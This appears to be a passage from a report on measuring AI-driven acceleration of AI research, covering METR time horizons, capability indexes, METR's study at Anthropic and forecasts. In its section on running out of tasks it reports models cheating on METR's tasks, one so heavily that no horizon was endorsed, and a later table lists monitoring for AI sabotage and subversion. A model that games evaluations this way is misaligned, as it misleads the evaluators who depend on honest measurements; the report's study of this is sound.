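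Even a perfect trial of individual researchers could not settle whether a threshold on overall progress had been crossed. Suppose a company measured a labour speed-up of exactly 6 times. Under the range of assumptions Greenblatt considers plausible, that is enough to double overall progress if labour's exponent is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5 or 0.3. More participants would not help, because the uncertainty is about computing power and the sources of past progress, which the trial does not measure. A trial of programmers' tasks also cannot detect whether the extra experiments produced better models, or whether those models did any harm.

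OpenAI's High level suits a trial better, because it can be read as a doubling of each researcher's work, which a well-run trial could detect. But the level is defined against a 2024 baseline, and researchers who have since reorganised their work around AI would probably do worse without it now than they did then. If so, a trial that simply took AI away would exaggerate the uplift.

One way around this is to compare each new model with the one before it, since researchers may be more willing to work with the previous model than with none. Multiplying the results would give the total gain since 2024, but the errors would multiply too. If each comparison could be off by a factor of 1.3 either way, and the errors were independent, a chain of four could be off by a factor of about 1.7. A true doubling could then be measured as a gain of anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4 times.

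A company could also run the trial on whole projects, giving some teams the new model and others the old one for a month. The result would include time spent waiting for chips and choosing what to try, which trials of short tasks miss. But the teams with the old model would get less done, and this loss would grow as AI improves. For example, a researcher who works ten times as fast with AI would lose 90% of their output in each week without it.

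## Can task-horizon measures serve as the line?

Testing the model itself avoids this problem, because nobody has to work without AI. The best-known measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A threshold can then be a length of time, which is easy to understand. The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's Critical level proposed a halt once the 50% horizon passes two months.

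### How METR computes a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear result that a program can grade, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, METR counts it as a 4-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates.

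The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*k*).

The exponent *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when the task is as long as the horizon. METR gets the 80% horizon by finding the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

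For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which makes *k* about 0.8. On that curve, the model has a 36% chance of completing tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

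Horizons measure task difficulty. People often misread them as the time an AI system can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

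The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who knew the code well might finish a "2-hour" task much sooner.

### The trend and its changes

METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR released a new version of its task suite, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that release, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. METR's later fit for models since 2023 gives a slightly longer doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

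Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in annual growth. Task horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every 210 days, 7-fold if they double every 129 days, and 11-fold if they double every 105 days.

The speed-up seems to have begun with reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability but warned that it might not extend beyond programming and mathematics. Developers can train models by trial and error in those subjects because a program can check the answers.

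Part of the speed-up may also come from how horizons convert human time into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Metavert's account, the best models' horizons rose from about 4 minutes to between 15 and 30 minutes during 2024, which is within that 2-to-30-minute range. This effect cannot explain the growth since then, which has been in hours.

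The latest horizons in METR's data file, as of October 2026, were:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min |
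| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h |

When Opus 4.6 came out, its 50% horizon had jumped while its 80% horizon had barely moved, and commenters on *METR Time Horizons* wondered whether the two trends had separated. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was about 10 for that model but 5.6 for Mythos Preview, close to the usual value, so the jump was probably noise.

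### When would the horizon reach two months?

The critique set the number at two months because a good researcher without AI takes about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. It described the number as somewhat arbitrary, and perhaps too permissive, but included it to make the commitment concrete.

Two months of work is about 334 hours. METR first estimated Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours". A 16-hour horizon would have to double about 4.4 times to reach 334 hours, which would take about 460 days at the 105 days per doubling that the critique assumed. But the interval around METR's estimate ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the same calculation gives about 560 days from the low end and 270 days from the high end.

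The newer fit gives a later date. From 17.4 hours, at 129 days per doubling, the horizon reaches two months after about 550 days. Counting from the model's release in April 2026, that is October 2027. The table shows what happens when one part of the calculation changes:

| Change | Days from April 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | October 2027 |
| Horizon was really 55.1 hours | 340 | March 2027 |
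| Horizon was really 8.5 hours | 680 | February 2028 |
| Doubling takes 104 days | 440 | June 2027 |
| Doubling takes 158 days | 670 | February 2028 |
| Doubling slows to the old 210 days | 900 | September 2028 |
| Threshold uses the 80% horizon | 870 | August 2028 |
| Two months means 1,460 clock hours | 820 | July 2028 |

The last two rows are choices about wording, and each moves the date by nine months or more. The critique's estimate that the halt would come in "roughly, hopefully, two years" fits clock hours better than working hours. Working hours match METR's method, because METR times people while they work. A rule that specified only "two months" would leave room for a damaging argument over its meaning just as a company approached the threshold.

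A slowdown is also plausible. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow as fast.

### Running out of tasks

A test is *saturated* when the best models do so well that it can no longer separate them. METR warns that its suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The proposed threshold is about 20 times longer than those 16 hours.

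In March, Cotra (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and noted that human completion times are more often guessed for long tasks. She thought her METR colleagues might struggle to build tasks hard enough to last the year, and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of it. The 129-day trend gives about 76 hours for that date.

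By June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including research tasks, and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on general trends and some information from Anthropic, as well as the tests.

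Building a suite for the two-month threshold would take a lot of skilled work. If METR wanted 20 tasks of 334 hours each, with three people attempting each one, the attempts would take about 20,000 hours, or ten person-years. Even if everyone worked at the same time, the attempts would take two months, about half as long as horizons have been taking to double.

Cheating also makes long tasks harder to score. In METR's report on the frontier in early 2026, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR would not endorse any horizon estimate for it. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If horizons double every 129 days, the model was therefore 21 months, nine months or less than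 six weeks from the two-month threshold, depending on the scoring rule.

Errors in the human times matter less than this, but they still matter. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the crossing date by about five months. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

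The result also depends on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to a different set of machine-learning tasks and got about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Its doubling time of 4.8 months was similar to METR's. A rule based on a fixed horizon would have to specify the task suite, its version and how to score cheating.

### Tests closer to AI research

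Software tasks are only part of AI research, so evaluators have also built research-specific tests. An early example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research engineering tasks. It is now part of METR's suite, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and shares the suite's main limitation, which is that a program must be able to grade the answers.

METR tried to overcome this in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and their title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and horizons on checkable tasks were still growing exponentially.

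Models did worse at tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. But people have to grade such work one piece at a time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on it to remain hard to establish.

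This weakness matters for a research threshold because a model could exceed a two-month time horizon on checkable tasks and still waste a research team's computing power on bad ideas.

OpenAI instead studied the tasks that its own researchers give to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

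A single task horizon would hide how widely agents' success can vary with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). A company might safely leave an agent to watch a training run overnight while still checking nearly all of its inference code by hand.

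OpenAI's percentages also allow a rough estimate of a horizon. Treating each band as a task near its middle and fitting METR's curve to each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach 334 hours in late 2029, two years later than on METR's suite. Two points per month are too few to test whether the curve fits, but the difference from METR's suite is large enough to show how much the choice of tasks matters.

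Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. He uses scores on a capabilities index to estimate METR-style horizons for recent models, and finds them 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. His figures imply that the companies' agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 to 12 minutes. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

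He is right that a METR horizon is a poor guide to what a company can delegate, and METR warns against reading it that way. But the company figures don't show the true horizon either. METR's times come mostly from tasks that somebody has completed, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request or an idea that could never have worked. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the success rates in the data OpenAI published in September left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

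*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a study from outside the AI companies, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### From a horizon to a speed-up

An evaluator could not tell from an agent's task horizon alone how much the agent speeds up research, even if the horizon were measured perfectly. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 10 hours, and the person does the work by hand whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's result takes 1 hour, each task takes the person 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 hours on average, so they work about 1.7 times as fast. If checking takes 5 hours, the average is 10 hours and they gain nothing, even though the agent's horizon is the same.

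The one explicit guess linking a horizon to a speed-up looks inaccurate so far. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that models with a six-month horizon, which it expected by early 2028, would probably speed up companies' research about twofold. By METR's estimate, Anthropic had nearly doubled its research pace by October 2026, probably mainly because of AI. The trend at that time implied a horizon of about 50 hours for public models, a twentieth of six months of work. Companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, but Anthropic's would have had to be about a year and a half ahead to reach a six-month horizon.

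This is a serious problem for the two-month proposal. It was meant to trigger well before OpenAI's fivefold pace, and it may still do so. But if METR's estimate is roughly right, a company could nearly double its pace, or more than double it, long before its models reached a two-month horizon. The proposed threshold would then be late by Anthropic's standard.

### What a horizon is good for

Task horizons have advantages over surveys and internal records. METR publishes its method, analysis code and data, and the same suite can test models from any company. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the measure, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Evaluators can also run the test before a model has had time to speed up research or contribute to a weapon. An evaluation typically takes METR one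 or two weeks.

These advantages are greatest at lengths where the suite has plenty of tasks. Suppose a company had agreed to reassess all its risks when a model's 50% horizon passed eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a central estimate above that, but its interval reached down to 5.3 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model in METR's table whose whole interval lay above eight hours, so in spring 2026 an evaluator could have concluded with some confidence that a model had passed the threshold. An eight-hour threshold is at least as arbitrary as a two-month one, but evaluators can tell when a model has passed it.

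Task horizons may also be more useful for detecting a change of pace than for marking a fixed level. If an error makes every model's horizon 2.3 times too long, the level is badly wrong but the doubling time is unaffected. This works only while the task suite can still measure the newest models, and METR has had the most trouble measuring those.

A threshold of either kind would need better access than METR has had. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and by October it had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A company may have been using a model in its own research for months before METR publishes the model's horizon.

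## Can the pace of progress be measured and traced to AI?

Anthropic's pace threshold and OpenAI's Critical level both depend on how fast models improve from one to the next. The direct way to measure this is to score successive models on one scale and check whether the scores have started to rise faster. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, though finding the cause of a speedup is harder than measuring it.

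### One score from many benchmarks

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress for long. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic notes that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI introduced its version, the ECI, in October 2025 to get round this problem. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

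expected benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to task lengths. A computer looks for the values that best match all the results at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect these benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

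### Are the steps equal?

Comparing slopes makes sense only if ten points near the bottom of the scale represent as much progress as ten points near the top. The formula makes them equal in one sense, because on any given benchmark, steps of the same size multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor.

Suppose a model scores 50%, and each step multiplies the odds by 2.7. The first step takes the score to 73%, the second to 88% and the third to 95%. These steps count as equal progress on the index, although the gains are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points.

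If effective compute grows by the same factor every year while scores rise in a straight line, each point on the index also corresponds to roughly the same multiplication of effective compute. Doubling the slope of the scores then means doubling the pace in the sense used in Anthropic's worked example.

But the choice of curve is partly a convention. Statisticians also use an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, which looks almost the same. On that curve, the third step in the example is a fifth smaller than the first, so progress that is steady on the original scale appears to slow down. Both curves rank the models the same way.

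The problem gets worse as benchmarks saturate. Going from 97% to 98.5% doubles the odds of a right answer, just as going from 50% to 67% does. On a test with 200 questions, the first improvement takes 3 more right answers and the second takes about 33. A few mistakes in the answer key could therefore change the newest models' scores substantially.

### Finding a bend in the trend

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time and splits the trend at an earlier model. It fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores used to rise 12 points a year and now rise 18, the ratio is 1.5.

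Anyone who chooses where to split the data after seeing it is likely to find a bend, because a chance run of strong models looks like one. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by comparing seven trend shapes, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen gradually. Another shape can bend at one point, but only if the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

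Individual scores are also noisy. On Epoch AI's index, the top score among non-reasoning models rose 7 points in nine months, from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The uncertainty range for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone was almost 9 points wide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability really rises 10 points a year, and a company scores six models spread evenly over the year, each with a standard error of 2 points. The measured slope would fall between 5.3 and 14.7 points a year in 95% of cases, so chance alone could make progress look almost 50% faster than it is. With twelve models, the range narrows to 6.4–13.6. A company can also score models it never releases, so it can measure its own pace much better than outsiders can.

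### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa reports that it neither requested nor received access to those models.

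METR could also date a model from the day most of Anthropic's employees got access to it. That date is better than the public launch date for measuring research automation, because a model can begin speeding up its successor's development as soon as researchers have it.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
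|---|---|
| Main analysis, using the AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Most, but not all, of the team shared the overall judgement, which also drew on evidence that METR could not publish.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models belong in the fit. The range of 1.1 to 2.9, whose low end would mean hardly any acceleration, comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which is the problem of unequal steps again. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so retesting the same models on the same benchmarks would do little to narrow the range.

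Data from unreleased models strengthened the case that the change was lasting. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. An unusually large training run could produce such a jump, and a line fitted through too few later models would make it look like a steeper trend. When recent internal models were added, the steeper trend continued and the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

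The lower figure for all developers, 1.4, is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, while the second would be more a reason to distrust the 1.4.

Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. This matters for Anthropic's threshold, which uses the *fastest* sustained pace from before AI helped much. If that pace was 20% above METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6 times.

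METR adds that the true acceleration could be higher if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than it appears, or lower if causes other than AI mattered more. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated and consist of well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain to what extent faster progress on those tasks carries over to messier work.

### What Anthropic removed

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they bear directly on whether software progress sped up, which readers now have to infer from test scores.

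Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, since acceleration is the concern, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, in METR's words, "much more than would be ideal".

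METR also disclosed possible pressures on that judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also said it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. This left a gap unrelated to redaction.

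### What else could have steepened the trend?

A bend in the trend shows roughly when the pace changed but not why, since more chips, more staff or a new training method could all produce the same bend. METR therefore had to look at each separately.

Of the possible explanations for faster progress, growth in training compute is the easiest to check. In Anthropic's worked example, doubling the overall pace with chips alone would require training compute to grow 27-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, and the company's own records would almost certainly show such a jump. METR studied those records and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

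Even so, the effects of compute and software are hard to separate, because some algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at one training budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times larger. Part of what looks like new software progress may therefore come from using an older idea at a larger scale.

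METR's finding is also about the compute used for *training*. If a company moves chips from other work to capabilities experiments, its research will speed up without any help from AI. The cancelled check could have shown whether Anthropic had moved any chips from safety work.

Hiring probably played some part, and one researcher told METR that it was likely the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic was already hiring during the baseline period, so only staff growth beyond the usual rate could help explain the increase. On the simplest assumptions about labour and compute, twice the expected staff would make overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Making progress 1.9 times as fast through hiring alone would take about eight times the expected staff, even if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones. Hiring could therefore explain a modest part of the increase but is very unlikely to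 explain all of it.

New training methods are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The trend in task horizons seems to have steepened when reasoning models arrived in 2024, before AI was writing much of the companies' code. Another discovery of that size in late 2025 would have steepened Anthropic's trend without showing up in records of chips or staff. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

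AI may also have helped to find the new methods. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. One of those extra experiments could lead to a better training method that a person thought of but nobody would have tested without AI. This is a believable account of how AI speeds up progress, but it doesn't show by how much.

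METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls that figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for the attribution were redacted. METR did report that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" there. Most of the effect so far must therefore come from AI helping people.

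Evaluators who rule out alternatives one by one will credit AI with the effects of any cause they overlook. Comparing the stages of building a model could guard against this. If AI is the cause, the stages where it does the most work should have sped up the most. METR published no acceleration or attribution figures for individual stages, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

### How much of the 1.9 belongs to AI?

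A pace of 1.9 times the old level is a gain of 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of that gain, it contributed 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level.

Two similar rules give different results for these figures. If a rule requires AI *by itself* to double the pace, 1.72 is clearly short. If it requires the pace to double for reasons *plausibly* due to AI, the number to compare with 2 is the full 1.9, which is within measurement error of the line, and a share of 80% easily satisfies the second condition. The table shows AI's contribution for other values:

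| Overall speed-up | If AI's share is 60% | If it is 80% | If it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.30× | 1.40× | 1.50× |
| 1.9× | 1.54× | 1.72× | 1.90× |
| 2.25× | 1.75× | 2.00× | 2.25× |
| 2.8× | 2.08× | 2.44× | 2.80× |

If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, the overall pace has to reach 2.25 times the baseline before AI alone has doubled it. The difference between "from AI" and "plausibly due to AI" therefore raises the required pace by an eighth. If AI's share were 60%, the required pace would rise by a third, to 2.67 times the baseline.

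Anthropic's policy uses the looser wording about causes, but it also requires the pace to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. On METR's central figures, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the baseline. Double that is 2.36, and the measured pace of 1.9 falls short of it. Cotra, who restates the threshold using only the fastest earlier pace, concludes from the same study that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. The size of AI's contribution therefore affects the result even under a rule that requires only a plausible link.

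None of these figures is accurate to two decimal places. The 80% is for October 2026, whereas the 0.9 is an average over the year before, when AI's share was probably smaller. If AI's share averaged 60% over that year, its contribution to the average pace was 1.54. AI's contribution to the latest pace could be much larger, because the pace may have risen during the year.

### Better records of automation

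In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics that companies could track. Many of them are meant to monitor oversight, so they vary widely in how much they would help with attribution:

| Metric | What it records | Use for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skill | What AI can do alone | Limited: shows potential |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Which does research tasks best | Some |
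| Oversight red-teaming | Whether monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research | None |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to cheat, deceive or sabotage | None |
| Compute efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed performance | Measures the effect only |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains by task and team | Some |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching training runs | Some |
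| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | High |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Errors, and when people found them | Little |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to undermine research | None |
| Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | High |
| Distribution of compute | Chips used for each activity | High |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Some |
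| Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Some |

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring software progress, but Chan and colleagues warn that it cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data or larger training runs, let alone show who or what found the improvements.

Records of headcount and compute would help rule out the main alternative explanations, but headcount is easy to misread. Fewer researchers could be a sign of automation, but people may become more valuable while AI still needs their direction, so a company could automate heavily and hire faster at the same time. The distribution of compute is more revealing because it would show whether the company had moved chips into experiments and was using more computing power to run its own models internally.

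The capital share, which is compute spending divided by all research spending, should rise as AI takes over work from people. It would also rise if a company bought chips for a larger training run, so it means little without a breakdown of how the company uses its chips.

Records of how researchers spend their time could be the most direct evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort what is on researchers' screens into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If researchers moved from writing code to directing agents shortly before progress sped up, AI would be a more likely cause of the speedup. But a change in company priorities could also shift how people spend their time, and the software would miss work done away from a screen, such as thinking about a problem on a walk. Staff may also object to being watched.

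A good case that AI sped up progress would combine several of these records. Suppose a company's headcount and experiment compute stayed on their old trends, its researchers spent far more time directing AI, and compute efficiency improved most in the areas where they did so. A lucky discovery could still explain the improvement, but AI would be the better explanation. If headcount and experiment compute had also jumped, the same rise in efficiency would be much weaker evidence of AI's contribution.

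Companies could provide some of this without publishing their methods. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect sensitive figures, such as the distribution of compute and the capital share, and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can already estimate some compute use from public sources, and headcount from sources such as LinkedIn profiles. They could use those estimates to test the claim that hiring was the main cause of faster progress, but not to determine whether an AI agent ran the experiment that led to a better model.

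## Can a forecast of acceleration trigger the line?

If Anthropic was progressing at double its old rate, then during METR's eleven-week study it made as much progress as it would once have made in 22 weeks. A threshold that requires a confirmed speed-up therefore triggers late, and even later if the pace is rising.

Anthropic's pace test covers a doubling that the company observes *or expects*, and Anthropic relied on an expected doubling when it declared the threshold met in November 2026. The wording doesn't specify how likely an expected doubling must be or when it must occur. Whether an expected doubling can work as a pass/fail rule depends on how people forecast acceleration and how often they get it right.

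### Asking a panel

One way to get a forecast is to ask people for probabilities. METR (2025) did this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

The median expert put the chance of progress at three times its 2018–2024 pace at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. The question is much stricter than Anthropic's test because the pace has to triple rather than double, and stay that high for two years starting by the beginning of 2027. By Anthropic's rough estimate of 2018–2024 growth, tripling the pace would require effective compute to grow more than 40,000-fold a year. Someone could be confident that the pace in Anthropic's test would double and still give this question a low probability.

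METR also asked how forecasts would change if AI passed certain tests. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks barely changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the threefold pace more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

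The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher figures when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. So even if forecasters agreed that progress will speed up, the size of the harm would be almost as uncertain.

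METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants. Answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two participants could have changed some of the combined figures a lot.

### Models in which AI speeds up its own improvement

A growth model calculates the speed-up from assumptions about research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two such models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both start from an estimate of the training compute needed for AI that can do everything people can. They divide AI research into many tasks and assume AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. This automation adds to research effort, which raises effective compute further and leads to more automation.

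Adding this loop can change the forecast substantially. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson added it to an older model that had no self-improvement, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

The answer depends most on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software efficiency takes six months to double the first time, and that each later doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. Software progress is running at twice its starting pace once a doubling takes three months:

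| Time saved on each doubling | Wait until the pace has doubled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15 months |
| 10% | 30 months |
| 5% | 5 years |
| None | Never |

Nobody can currently tell whether the figure is 5% or 20%. It depends partly on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data. A growth model is useful for finding which assumptions would lead to a fast takeoff, but a company could get almost any date it wanted from one by choosing among defensible inputs.

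### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. The group now publishes regular forecasts, which it revised sharply because of METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, about five months ahead of the scenario.

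They then forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is close to Anthropic's replacement test. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
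| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Full growth model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
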